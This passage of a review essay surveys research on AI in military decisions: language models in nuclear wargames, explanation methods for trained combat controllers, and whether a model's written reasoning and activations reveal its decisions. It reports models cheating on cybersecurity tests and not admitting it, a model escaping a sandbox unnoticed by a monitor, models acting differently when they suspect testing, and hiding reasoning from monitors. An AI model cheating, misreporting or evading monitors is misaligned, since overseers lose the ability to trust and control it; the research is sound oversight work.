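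The experiment also gave all eight nations the same settings, so every country became calmer at once. It did not test a restrained nation against an unrestrained one, which matters because a government can't choose its enemy's prompt. GPT-5.2's four open-ended defeats in Payne's tournament suggest what might happen to the restrained side. A nation that surrendered at the first threat would have scored very well, because the scoring does not measure whether nations achieved their goals, as Elbaum and Panter acknowledge.

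### The same question in Japanese

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) varied only the language of the prompt. Nine models each advised a country, Alpha, on the last move of a ten-round game about a scarce resource. Alpha had nuclear weapons and its opponent had none, so a launch would win the game with no risk of retaliation. The prompt said that Alpha's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians or morality. Touchent presented the scenario as an academic board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes.

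When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93% of 30 runs in English and 17% in Japanese. Switching to Japanese lowered the rate from 40% to zero when Alpha was winning comfortably, but made almost no difference when Alpha was about to lose (97% against 90%). When Alpha was winning, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% of the English runs and 13% of the Japanese ones, but in all the French and Portuguese ones. So changing the language can also remove restraint seen in English tests.

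A Claude model had translated the prompts, which might have altered their meaning slightly. Touchent therefore kept the prompt in English and changed only the language Claude Sonnet was told to reason in. In the scenario where Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. This rules out translation errors as the main cause of the difference.

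Claude Sonnet launched in 40% of English runs of this scenario when it had no instruction about language. Telling it to do all its analysis in English, the language it was already using, raised that to 93%.

Touchent suggests that Japanese text about nuclear weapons dwells more on victims, so a model reasoning in Japanese would be more likely to think of them. Claude did write about moral cost and millions of lives in the Japanese runs, but nobody outside the companies that train the models can check this explanation against the training data. Japanese had no such effect on five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, and four of those five launched nearly every time in any language.

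### Newer models and real countries

All these experiments use invented countries. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses real ones as the decision-makers. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which state had to decide and whether the text stressed a threat to its survival. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the options were to do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force.

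No model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 1.9% of its escalation answers. Nuclear threats were more common, and the combined rate of threats and use ran from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Across all the models, the rate was 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines, and some, such as Pakistan, threaten early use to deter a conventional attack. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic strike raised the rate for three of the eight models, by at most 8.3 percentage points.

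The models often answered the same scenario differently from one run to the next. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and in 24% of cases a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The order of the options also varied between runs, but this had little effect overall. DeepSeek was the least consistent, giving the same answer in all five runs on a quarter of the prompts. Gemini was the most consistent, at 72%, and also chose nuclear use most often.

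The rate below 2% can't be compared directly with the rates in Payne's table, because Jensen and colleagues count single answers and Payne counts games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns, so each contained about 31 choices by the two players together. If each choice carried a 1.9% chance of nuclear use, independently of the others, about 45% of games would include at least one nuclear use. By a rough calculation from Payne's figures, between 28 and 70 of the roughly 650 choices in the tournament were at 450 or above, which is 4 to 11%. That is still higher than the benchmark's rate, but much closer to it than Payne's per-game rates of 64 to 86%.

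GPT-5.2 took part in all three nuclear experiments, and its behaviour varied widely with the scenario. In the benchmark it almost never chose nuclear use. In Payne's tournament it passed the tactical threshold in 17% of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Against Touchent's defenceless opponent it launched in 93 to 100% of runs.

### How far the results carry

Payne says that 21 games are enough to identify major patterns but not to establish firm statistics for every finding. The benchmark's unstable answers make the small sample a more serious problem. If a model often answers the same question differently on the next attempt, a crisis played once shows only one of many ways it could have gone, and a single early choice can change everything that follows. The benchmark has enough answers to measure instability well, but each one responds to a fixed text rather than to an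 opponent who reacts, so it can't show two systems driving each other to escalate.

The complaint that the prompts reward winning is fair for Payne and even more so for Touchent, whose scenario is designed to make a launch the best move. But Rivera and colleagues point out that real military users would also give their systems goals and background. An adviser that showed restraint only when it wasn't told to win would be of limited use. A better test would reward a model for protecting its country's interests, including avoiding a nuclear war, and would score both sides as losers if one broke out.

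Payne's characters may also have shaped the models' behaviour. The briefing for Beta's leader describes an unpredictable, dramatic person whose decision-making is "intuitive with bravado", and Gemini described itself in almost the same words when it played that part. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its distinctive style in both, which is a good reason to think that the briefing doesn't fully explain the behaviour.

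Without a human comparison, nobody can say whether the models were unusually aggressive. People also escalated in RAND's wargame. Jensen and colleagues' benchmark has no human answers, but they mention an earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers changed when the scenario changed.

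Developers also replace models quickly. Payne used Claude Sonnet 4, Jensen and colleagues used version 4.5 and Touchent used 4.6, all in papers from the same year. Any ranking of the models is therefore soon out of date, and military users may not run these versions. Scale AI, for example, has adapted Meta's Llama 3 into Defense Llama, a model for military planning. Jensen and colleagues warn that a system with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the public model it is built on, and they recommend testing each such system separately, with repeated runs.

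## How can the decisions of a trained combat controller be explained?

A language model in a wargame writes out reasons for its moves, though they may not be the real ones. A trained controller that steers a drone or aims a gun produces only numbers, such as a throttle setting and a rudder angle, many times a second. Explaining one of its decisions means working from its inputs, those numbers, and the network that turns one into the other. Researchers call this field explainable reinforcement learning, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites applications ranging from traffic signals to close air combat.

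### AI pilots, from AlphaDogfight to the X-62A

In August 2020, DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between AI pilots flying simulated F-16 fighter jets at close range. Agents from eight teams fought opponents supplied by the organisers, then each other, and the winner fought an experienced F-16 pilot. According to *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), the supplied opponents ranged from "Zombie", which flew straight and level at a fixed speed, to an agent that had learned entirely by self-play. Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat the other teams and then beat the pilot 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

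The simulated task was easier than real combat because Heron's agent always received the exact state of both aircraft, which never happens in a real fight (Aviation Today, 2020).

AI agents have since flown real jets, mainly the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. They piloted it on 12 test flights in December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. DARPA's *ACE program achieves world first for AI in aerospace* (2024) announced the first real dogfights between an F-16 flown by AI and one flown by a person. In tests that ended in April 2026, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft 27 times in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* identifies the target as a crewed T-38 training jet.

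In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was also flying a standard F-16 with an added autonomy kit, while a pilot in the cockpit monitored it and could take back control. The next programme will test several agents in flight and aims at combat beyond visual range. The outgoing programme manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said that many hard questions remained about how well combat AI performs and whether people can trust it. The AI pilots that fought each other in 2020 did so in simulation, and in the real dogfights and intercepts the other aircraft had a human crew.

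### What a readable design can explain

The simplest way to study an AI pilot is to watch it. Janes reported that Heron replayed its agent's flight paths in a visualisation tool and held debriefings with a subcontractor to find performance problems. An expert can see from a replay what the agent did and guess why.

Lockheed Martin's agent, which came second, is easier to explain because its designers built it from named parts. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes three separate controllers and a selector network that chooses between them ten times a second. The "control zone" controller tries to get behind the opponent, where the opponent cannot shake it off. The "aggressive shooter" takes the most damaging shots even if they leave it exposed, and the "conservative shooter" prioritizes holding a position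 from which it can keep scoring. An engineer can therefore tell, for example, when the agent switched from aggressive to conservative shooting.

The scores used in training also explain why the agent's two shooters learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. They were rewarded for pointing their nose at the opponent from any direction, whereas the control zone controller earned points for being behind its opponent. The full agent took shots of this kind when it beat a human pilot 5–0.

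This still doesn't explain why the selector switched at that moment, or why a controller pulled the stick as it did. Each controller is a network with 12,288 neurons in its hidden layer. Hand-written rules are easy to read, but *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) argues that they cannot cover every situation in air combat. Most methods therefore try to explain a network after training.

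### Which inputs moved the choice?

Suppose a drone chasing an enemy drone suddenly breaks off. Its battery is low and a second enemy aircraft is 700 metres behind it. The policy assigned breaking off a probability of 85%.

Feature attribution divides responsibility for a choice among the inputs. Engineers replace some inputs with typical values, here a well-charged battery or no aircraft behind, and record how the policy's output changes:

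| Battery | Aircraft behind | Probability of breaking off |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | No | 5% |
| Low | No | 15% |
| Typical | Yes | 25% |
| Low | Yes | 85% |

Removing the aircraft lowers the probability by 70 percentage points, and restoring the battery lowers it by 60. These effects add up to 130 points, but there are only 80 to explain (85 − 5). The sum is too high because each factor matters mainly in combination with the other.

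A common solution is the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. If the aircraft is added first, it adds 20 points (from 5 to 25). If it is added after the low battery, it adds 70 (from 15 to 85), so its Shapley value is 45. The battery adds 10 or 60, so its value is 35. The two values sum to 80, the total rise from 5 to 85. With 20 inputs there are about a million combinations, so programs usually test only a sample.

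A quicker method is to change each input slightly and measure how much the output changes. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) maps these sensitivities in a saliency map for an agent that steers an aircraft to a target around a no-fly zone. The agent's output became more sensitive to the distance to the target as the aircraft approached it. This is a useful check that the agent is behaving sensibly, but the scenario was simple.

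The results depend on which value engineers choose as typical. The share assigned to the aircraft behind could change if they replaced it with one three kilometres away instead of with empty sky. Engineers also can't tell from the 45 points why the aircraft affected the policy's decision. The drone may have been avoiding an attack or turning towards a better target.

### What would have changed the choice?

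A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the situation, usually the smallest, that would have led to a different action. Engineers could move the second aircraft back in the simulated input until the policy's output changes to continuing the chase. If that happens at 900 metres, they can say that the drone would have kept chasing had the aircraft been 200 metres farther away. They might also find that a battery at 35% would have had the same effect. Both explanations are true, and an operator's impression of the drone will depend on which one they see.

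Counterfactuals can help explain why a drone broke off a chase when another aircraft approached. If engineers change the scenario so that the aircraft is flying away, and the drone continues its chase, it probably broke off to avoid an attack.

In *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022) built a tool of this kind for a game in which trained units fight enemy units. Users choose a moment and read an explanation in plain language. They can then edit the history the agent received and see whether its behaviour changes.

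Editing a recorded flight can give the network an input that never occurred in training, for example if an aircraft is moved back 200 metres without a matching change in its earlier track. Reruns can also differ for reasons unrelated to the edit. Pope and colleagues found that identical networks with identical inputs gave slightly different outputs on different types of graphics processor, by about one part in a million. At 50 actions a second, these differences sometimes grew large enough to turn a win into a loss, so the team cut off the extra decimal places in the agent's inputs and actions. Engineers therefore need to show that they can reproduce a recorded flight before they change anything in it.

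Engineers need only the drone's own policy to find out what it would have done. To find out whether it would have been shot down had it continued, they also need to know how the enemy would have reacted.

### Fitting a readable copy

Distillation replaces the network with a simpler model that imitates it. Engineers run the trained policy through many simulated missions, record each situation and the action chosen, and fit a decision tree to the records. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. For example, the drone's tree might have it break off if an aircraft is within 900 metres behind it and its battery is below 35%.

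Fidelity measures how often the copy and the original agree. For a set *D* of situations that were not used to fit the tree:

fidelity = (number of situations in *D* where the tree and the policy choose the same action) / (number of situations in *D*)

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) fitted each decision tree to 100,000 recorded decisions by networks controlling simulated drones. The drones exchange messages while they search a 20 × 20 grid for three stationary targets. With five drones, the trees agreed with the networks 97.9% of the time. Trees that used only the raw observations agreed 78.2% of the time, so the higher agreement came mostly from features the researchers had designed, such as the distance to the nearest target.

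A decision tree trained to copy a neural network can also perform as well as the network. In *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021), the best tree averaged 195.2 in a commercial fighting game and the network averaged 194.2, a difference well within the normal variation between games.

It is less clear that people can read such trees. Farooq and Iqbal's trees have about 1,800 questions each. A person can follow a single decision, which passes through at most 15 questions, but nobody will take in the whole tree. Limiting the trees to ten questions per decision cut fidelity to 91.2%. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors extract the small parts, of 8 to 15 questions, that lead to likely collisions. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) pointed out that earlier work had not tested on people its claim that decision-tree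 policies were easier to understand.

### When the copy is wrong at the decisive moment

A tree can have high fidelity and still get the most important decisions wrong. If the drone breaks off in only one of every 500 decisions, a tree that always continues the chase has a fidelity of 99.8%. But it is wrong every time the drone breaks off, which is the decision the engineers wanted to explain.

In Farooq and Iqbal's experiment, 68% of the disagreements between a drone and its copy came when the drone had at least three others within communication range. Small error rates also add up over a mission. If the two had an independent 2.1% chance of disagreeing at each of 200 steps, they would disagree at least once in about 99% of missions (1 − 0.979²⁰⁰).

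Farooq and Iqbal show that if the tree copied from the network has a probability *p* of an accident, the original network's probability is at most *p* + *Hε*, where *H* is the number of steps and *ε* is the rate at which the two disagree. Here *Hε* is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2. Since a probability can never exceed 1, this limit gives no information about the network's safety.

Farooq and Iqbal respond by testing the networks directly. In 10,000 simulated missions, collisions occurred in 0.2%, against 0.3% predicted from the trees. Only 7% of the disagreements between the trees and the networks occurred close to another drone, which explains why the collision estimate was accurate. The trees were less accurate about success, predicting that the team would capture all three targets in 43.8% of missions, when with the networks it did so in 48.2%. All of these figures assume random starting positions.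 Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that the figures do not cover positions chosen by an adversary, and they recommend monitoring the drones in operation as well.

Better sampling can also help. A tree's small mistakes lead it into situations that the original policy would have avoided, so it has no examples of them to imitate. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) therefore collects training examples from the tree's own runs as well as the policy's. Engineers could also report fidelity separately for rare actions, so that a tree that never breaks off would score zero for that action.

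### Looking for ideas inside the network

Concept probing tests whether a network represents a human concept, such as being outflanked. Engineers simulate thousands of moments, label those in which enemies are on both sides of the drone, and record the network's activations. They then train a small classifier, called a probe, to identify the outflanked cases from the activations alone. If the drone is outflanked in half the moments and the probe is right in 95% of new cases, the activations contain information about whether it is outflanked.

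The same kind of probe might detect outflanking just as easily from the raw inputs, so the engineers should train one on those for comparison. The network may also represent being outflanked without using that information to decide. To test this, the engineers can change the activations that the probe reads and see whether the drone still breaks off.

A probe finds only the ideas that people think to look for. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) instead extracted concepts, without human labels, from the activations of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by self-play. The researchers kept the concepts that were new and that they could teach to another AI system. Four top grandmasters then studied example positions for each concept. After seeing AlphaZero's moves, they were better at finding the moves it would choose in positions that involved the same concepts. The concepts often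 combined familiar chess ideas in ways that departed from traditional principles.

Four players are too few to show how well this would work for others, but the result suggests that a network can contain useful ideas that experts lack and can learn. In *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics*, Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues (2025) adapt several explanation methods to simulated air combat and argue that the results could similarly help train military personnel. Pilots would have a harder time than the grandmasters, because a chess position doesn't change while an expert studies it.

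### What a second machine adds

Sometimes nothing in the situation explains the choice. For example, the drone might break off a chase with a full battery and no aircraft behind it. During training, continuing the chase earned 1 point if the target kept fleeing and lost 3 points if it turned and fired. Breaking off earned 0. If the target turns and fires with probability *p*, continuing earns (1 − *p*) − 3*p* = 1 − 4*p* points on average, so it is better than breaking off only when *p* is below 25%.

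If the drone's training opponents turned 40% of the time, continuing was worth −0.6 and the policy learned to break off. Against an enemy that turns 10% of the time, continuing would be worth 0.6, so breaking off would be a mistake. Attribution would correctly point to the target's distance and speed but miss the reason, which is an assumption about opponents that training built into the policy. The 40% is not an input, and the network may not contain it as a separate number. Engineers could uncover the assumption by retraining the drone against opponents that turn less often and checking whether it still breaks off.

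An explanation of a controller's behavior based on one opponent may also fail for another. Pope and colleagues recorded how often their selector used each of its three controllers, and the mix differed significantly between fights against an opponent that moved at random and those against a copy of the agent.

A distilled copy is also faithful only in the kinds of situations where engineers measured its fidelity. For example, the simulated runner that fell over when a blocker lay on the ground had never met such a blocker in ordinary training, so a tree fitted to its ordinary games would have had no examples of how the runner reacts to one.

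A combat controller's decisions are harder to explain when it has teammates. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng observe that most existing methods for groups of agents assume central control and do not deal with the uncertainty that arises when each agent acts separately. They propose summaries of how the agents order their tasks and cooperate. Enemies add a further difficulty, because researchers can run every teammate's policy but usually cannot run the enemy's.

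### Can explanations mislead operators?

A clear explanation can make an operator trust a system more even when the explanation is wrong. An operator who reads that the drone broke off because of its battery might fit a bigger battery, expecting that to fix the problem, when the real cause was the kind of opponent the drone had trained against. Plain language increases this risk. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, a language model writes the explanation from a decision tree that only imitates the policy, so both the tree and the language model can introduce mistakes.

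Supporters can reply that an explanation also makes a prediction, which can be tested. If, according to an explanation, the drone breaks off whenever an aircraft comes within 900 metres and the battery is below 35%, engineers can simulate 100 such cases, count how often it does, and discard the explanation if it predicts poorly. Wu and colleagues' editing tool lets users run small tests of this kind themselves.

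A similar test can check whether explanations help the people who read them. Researchers can show pilots several situations, ask them what the drone will do next, and compare those who had the explanation with those who did not. If the explanation makes pilots more confident but no more accurate, it does harm. Such tests would need to include unfaithful explanations as well as faithful ones. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) used only policies that its decision trees matched in at least 99% of test situations. This is a sensible way to study how people read accurate explanations, but it leaves out cases in which the tree copies the policy poorly.

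## What do a language model's written reasons and internal states reveal?

Unlike a drone's controller, a language model can put its reasons into words. Recent models usually write out a long stretch of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In a simulated crisis, this text records how each model assessed its rival. Readers can check, for each turn of Payne's wargame, whether a model's reasoning described its rival as bluffing and compare that with what the rival did next.

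A model's written reasons are good evidence of why it made a move only if they match the computation that produced the move, and they may not. To produce each word or part of a word, a language model passes all the text so far through dozens of layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate results, called activations, don't appear in the transcript. Each new piece of text becomes input for the next, so the written reasoning does affect the answer. But if a decision is simple enough, the model can make it within those layers and then write reasons that fit the decision but didn't lead to it.

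A language model's written reasoning is the best evidence of how it reached an answer when the problem is too hard to solve without writing out the steps. For example, a person who multiplies two four-digit numbers on paper usually has to write down the steps, so the steps show how they got the answer. Nobody needs written steps to multiply 7 by 8, so an explanation given afterwards may not match how the person got the answer.

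### Testing whether the written reasons are complete

Researchers can check a model's written reasons by introducing a known influence and seeing whether it appears in them. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses several tests of this kind. In one, the prompt contains a hint about the answer to a science question, and in another it gives the model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. A second AI system, the monitor, reads the reasoning without the final answer and has to work out whether something influenced the model. In other tests, the monitor has to identify which theorems the model used to solve a problem.

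Researchers could easily test a wargame in the same way, by running one turn many times with an intelligence report that the rival is short of fuel and many times without it. If the report raised the rate of attacks from 20% to 60% but the reasoning seldom mentioned fuel, the written reasons would be leaving out a real cause. A model is unlikely ever to mention some causes, such as the instruction to reason in English that more than doubled the rate of nuclear launches in Touchent's experiment.

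Models also leave out things their users would want to know. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, ran five of them through 475 cybersecurity tests each and looked for cheating, such as working around network restrictions. All five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Often the models didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning, and some wrote barely any reasoning for that step. When AISI asked them afterwards, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. Some wrote about whether an action would count as cheating, then took it anyway. AISI treats its counts as a lower bound because its monitor may have missed cases. AISI named military decision-making as a field where unintended actions could have very serious consequences.

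A model's written reasoning is still useful evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading it can catch far more misbehaviour than watching only the model's actions and outputs. An admission of misbehaviour in the text is strong evidence, but we can conclude little from the lack of one.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Written reasoning is becoming less informative because newer models need it less. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how monitorability could decline. That December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. The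 technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reported that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

One of AISI's tests measures how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working. It rates difficulty by the estimated time a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems rated at about 40 minutes, while the best model AISI had tested before reached about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

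Choosing between a protest and a blockade probably takes less calculation than a 40-minute competition problem. If skill at unwritten maths carries over to strategy, which the maths test doesn't establish, a model like this could choose many wargame moves without writing anything. The reasons it writes might then accurately describe its thinking, or they might be an explanation added to an answer it already had, as when someone who has memorised that 7 times 8 is 56 explains why.

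*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) reports that models get better at reasoning without writing as their perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. Lowering perplexity is one of the main aims of training bigger models, so silent reasoning improves with general progress. Some changes to a network's design also improve it. A defence ministry that upgrades to a better model should therefore expect the new model's written reasons to show less of its reasoning.

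### Can a model control what it writes?

A second worry is that a model that does write out its reasoning could leave particular plans out of the text. This looked unlikely early in 2026, when OpenAI tested how well models could follow instructions about the form and content of their own reasoning and found them surprisingly bad at it. Larger models were somewhat better, but the ability declined with more training after the text-prediction stage and with longer reasoning. By November, Wang and colleagues had reported that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can each increase models' control over their reasoning. They expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models get more intelligent.

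AISI also found that recent models are better than older ones at leaving a topic out of their reasoning on request, but they struggled to do so when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The finding covers only models that were explicitly told to omit a topic, and it does not estimate how often models do so unprompted.

A model that can control its text may still fail to deceive. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared control with successful deception across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the kind of control measured and the monitoring test used. The business magazine Inc. Russia, summarising OpenAI's study, notes that in some trials the models with more control were no better at getting past a monitor. Wang and colleagues call both their measures imperfect proxies.

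AISI tested more directly whether models can get past a monitor. It told them to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, but it still refused in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of the runs there ended in an unnoticed escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

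Models also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested or monitored. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told about a monitor. This is a concern for wargame research because a model that recognises a wargame as a test may write, and perhaps act, differently than it would when advising a real headquarters.

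Developers can accidentally make the problem worse. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways this happens. The most obvious is punishing a model in training for suspicious reasoning, which can teach it to write innocent-looking reasoning instead. Developers may also grade the reasoning by accident. Even if they grade only the final answer, training can change the reasoning too, because the same network writes both. A badly chosen reward can also have this effect. An army that trained its planning assistant to write calm, measured reasons might therefore change the reasons without changing the decisions.

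OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, quoted in the forum post *Astra is hard to monitor*, found that the model's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. The next version evaded monitors even better in some tests, according to OpenAI's report as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mowshowitz expects monitoring of models' reasoning to have little value soon where it matters most, but he acknowledges that monitors can still catch particular sabotage or escape attempts if they read both the reasoning and the actions.

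AISI is less pessimistic and considers monitoring still useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, though it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish regular measurements. It treats monitoring as a sequence of five conditions, each with its own indicator, so that outsiders can see which one failed first. Even perfectly honest written reasoning fails as a safeguard if the last condition isn't met, for instance because the monitor is too weak to recognise the harm or colludes with the model it watches.

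In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity", and "fragile" is still an accurate description.

### Finding a "threat" direction in the activations

The alternative is to read the model's activations directly. The clearest demonstration of this for conflict is *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), a psychology study partly funded by the US Air Force's research office. The researchers built a virtual town of 25 language-model agents, each with its own job and personality, and randomly split them into Group A and Group B. They then gave the agents beliefs about the other group and watched for hostility over three simulated days.

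The study distinguishes two kinds of threat. A realistic threat, or material threat, is one to people's safety or resources. A symbolic threat is one to their values or traditions. Before running the town, Abdurahman and colleagues wanted to know whether the model behind the agents represented these threats internally, so they went through the following steps:

1. They wrote 120 short texts about a material threat, such as people from another group blocking a subway entrance and refusing to let your group in. They also wrote 120 harmless texts on similar subjects, such as people from another community escorting your group between stops at night.
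2. They fed each text to the model and recorded the activations at every layer once it had read the last word.
3. They averaged the activations for the threatening texts, averaged those for the harmless texts, and subtracted the second average from the first.
4. They scaled the result to a length of 1.

The result is a direction in the space of possible activations. If *m*₁ is the average for the threatening texts and *m*₀ the average for the harmless ones, the direction is

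*v* = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / |*m*₁ − *m*₀|

The researchers score a new text with activations *h* by multiplying each number in *h* by the matching number in *v* and adding up the products. A high score means that the activations point strongly in the direction associated with the threatening texts.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. If the threatening texts average (5, 2) and the harmless ones average (2, −2), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing that by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A new text with activations (4, 1) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. One with (1, 0) scores only 0.6, so the probe rates it as much less threatening.

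Abdurahman and colleagues checked the direction on 300 new texts of each type. On average, threatening texts scored higher than harmless ones by 2.90 standard deviations for material threats and 1.25 for threats to values. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random threatening text would outscore a random harmless one about 98% of the time for material threats and 81% for threats to values. A separate direction distinguished the two kinds of threat.

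This shows that the activations contain the information, but texts about a blockade and an escort also differ in wording, so a simple program that counted words like "refusing" might separate many of them too. Abdurahman and colleagues matched the texts in length, structure and grammar, and the separation grew stronger in the later layers, which suggests that the model represented more than surface form. To find out whether the model uses this information when it acts, they had to change the activations.

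### Steering the model towards hostility

For this they computed a hostility direction from the model's behaviour instead of its reading. They described 20 everyday encounters with a member of the other group, told the model to respond either with hostility or without it, and subtracted the average activations of the peaceful responses from those of the hostile ones. They then took 20 new encounters, gave no instructions about hostility, and changed the activations in several upper layers as the model wrote each word:

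*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

The number *α* sets the steering strength, which was 2 in the main test. In the two-number example, steering with *α* = 2 changes (4, 1) to (5.2, 2.6) and raises the score from 3.2 to 5.2. Subtracting the same amount steers the model the other way.

GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 (not hostile) to 5 (extremely hostile). In one encounter, a member of Group B keeps talking during a film. Without steering, the model proposed politely asking for quiet, but with steering it proposed shocking the person with a taser and then killing them. The table gives the average ratings, including those for steering along the two threat directions.

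| Direction | Steered away | Not steered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility | 1.40 | 1.63 | 4.44 |
| Material threat | 1.29 | 1.31 | 1.59 |
| Threat to values | 1.26 | 1.33 | 1.70 |

The increase from 1.63 to 4.44 is large, but less surprising than it looks because the hostility direction came from the model's own hostile answers. Adding it is a little like telling the model to be hostile without using words. The result proves that this pattern of activations can produce hostile behaviour, but not that the same pattern is what makes an agent hostile in an ordinary run.

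The two lower rows matter more for escalation because they test whether a perceived threat leads to hostility. Steering toward threat raised the hostility ratings by only 0.28 and 0.37 points, and they stayed well below 3 (mildly hostile). Abdurahman and colleagues suspect that the steering directions carry over bits of the texts they came from, which blur the situation the model is supposed to respond to. When they raised the steering strength to 5, the model started to repeat itself and produce nonsense. The weak effect could therefore mean that perceived threat has little influence on this model, or that steering is a poor way to induce it. Steering away from threat changed almost nothing, though the ratings were already close to the bottom of the scale.

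### What happened in the town

The researchers repeatedly reminded the agents in the town of their beliefs. Depending on the condition, an agent might be told that it strongly felt physically threatened by Group B, or that it did not. Two kinds of threat, each present or absent, made four conditions, and the researchers ran each one ten times. A second language model then labelled each action as hostile or not.

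Material threat raised hostility about twice as much as threats to values did (estimated effects of 0.33 and 0.16 on the statistical model's logarithmic scale). When a material threat was already present, adding a threat to values made almost no difference. Hostile acts peaked early and then declined, even though the reminders never stopped.

Agents also used more hateful language as threat increased, such as calling on others to fight back because Group B "only understands force". This language did not predict more hostile acts later, but favouring one's own group did. Threats to values led to hostile acts almost entirely by increasing this favouritism. This is another reason not to rely on what agents say when monitoring them.

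Peaceful contact between the groups had the largest effect. Nobody had programmed it, and agents in the threatened groups had about as much of it as the others. When agents had more friendly or neutral encounters in one hour, they committed fewer hostile acts in the next. The researchers controlled the threats but not the contact. They adjusted for each agent's recent hostility, but agents who were calmer for some other reason could still have had more peaceful encounters and committed fewer hostile acts.

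In 160 further simulations, Abdurahman and colleagues varied where the agents lived and how large the groups were. Keeping the groups apart reduced hostility overall, but when one group had 20 members and the other had 5, the larger group was responsible for most of the remaining hostility. The agents didn't know which group was larger.

The model's internal hostility readings did not always match its behaviour. Statements about a threat to values stood out from harmless statements by 6.4 standard deviations on the hostility direction, compared with 3.9 for statements about material threat, but material threat produced more hostile acts. Using the hostility scores to judge which agents were more dangerous would therefore have ranked the two groups in the wrong order. The scores were taken as the model read a sentence, while the acts came from three days of planning and conversation, so the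 two could easily differ.

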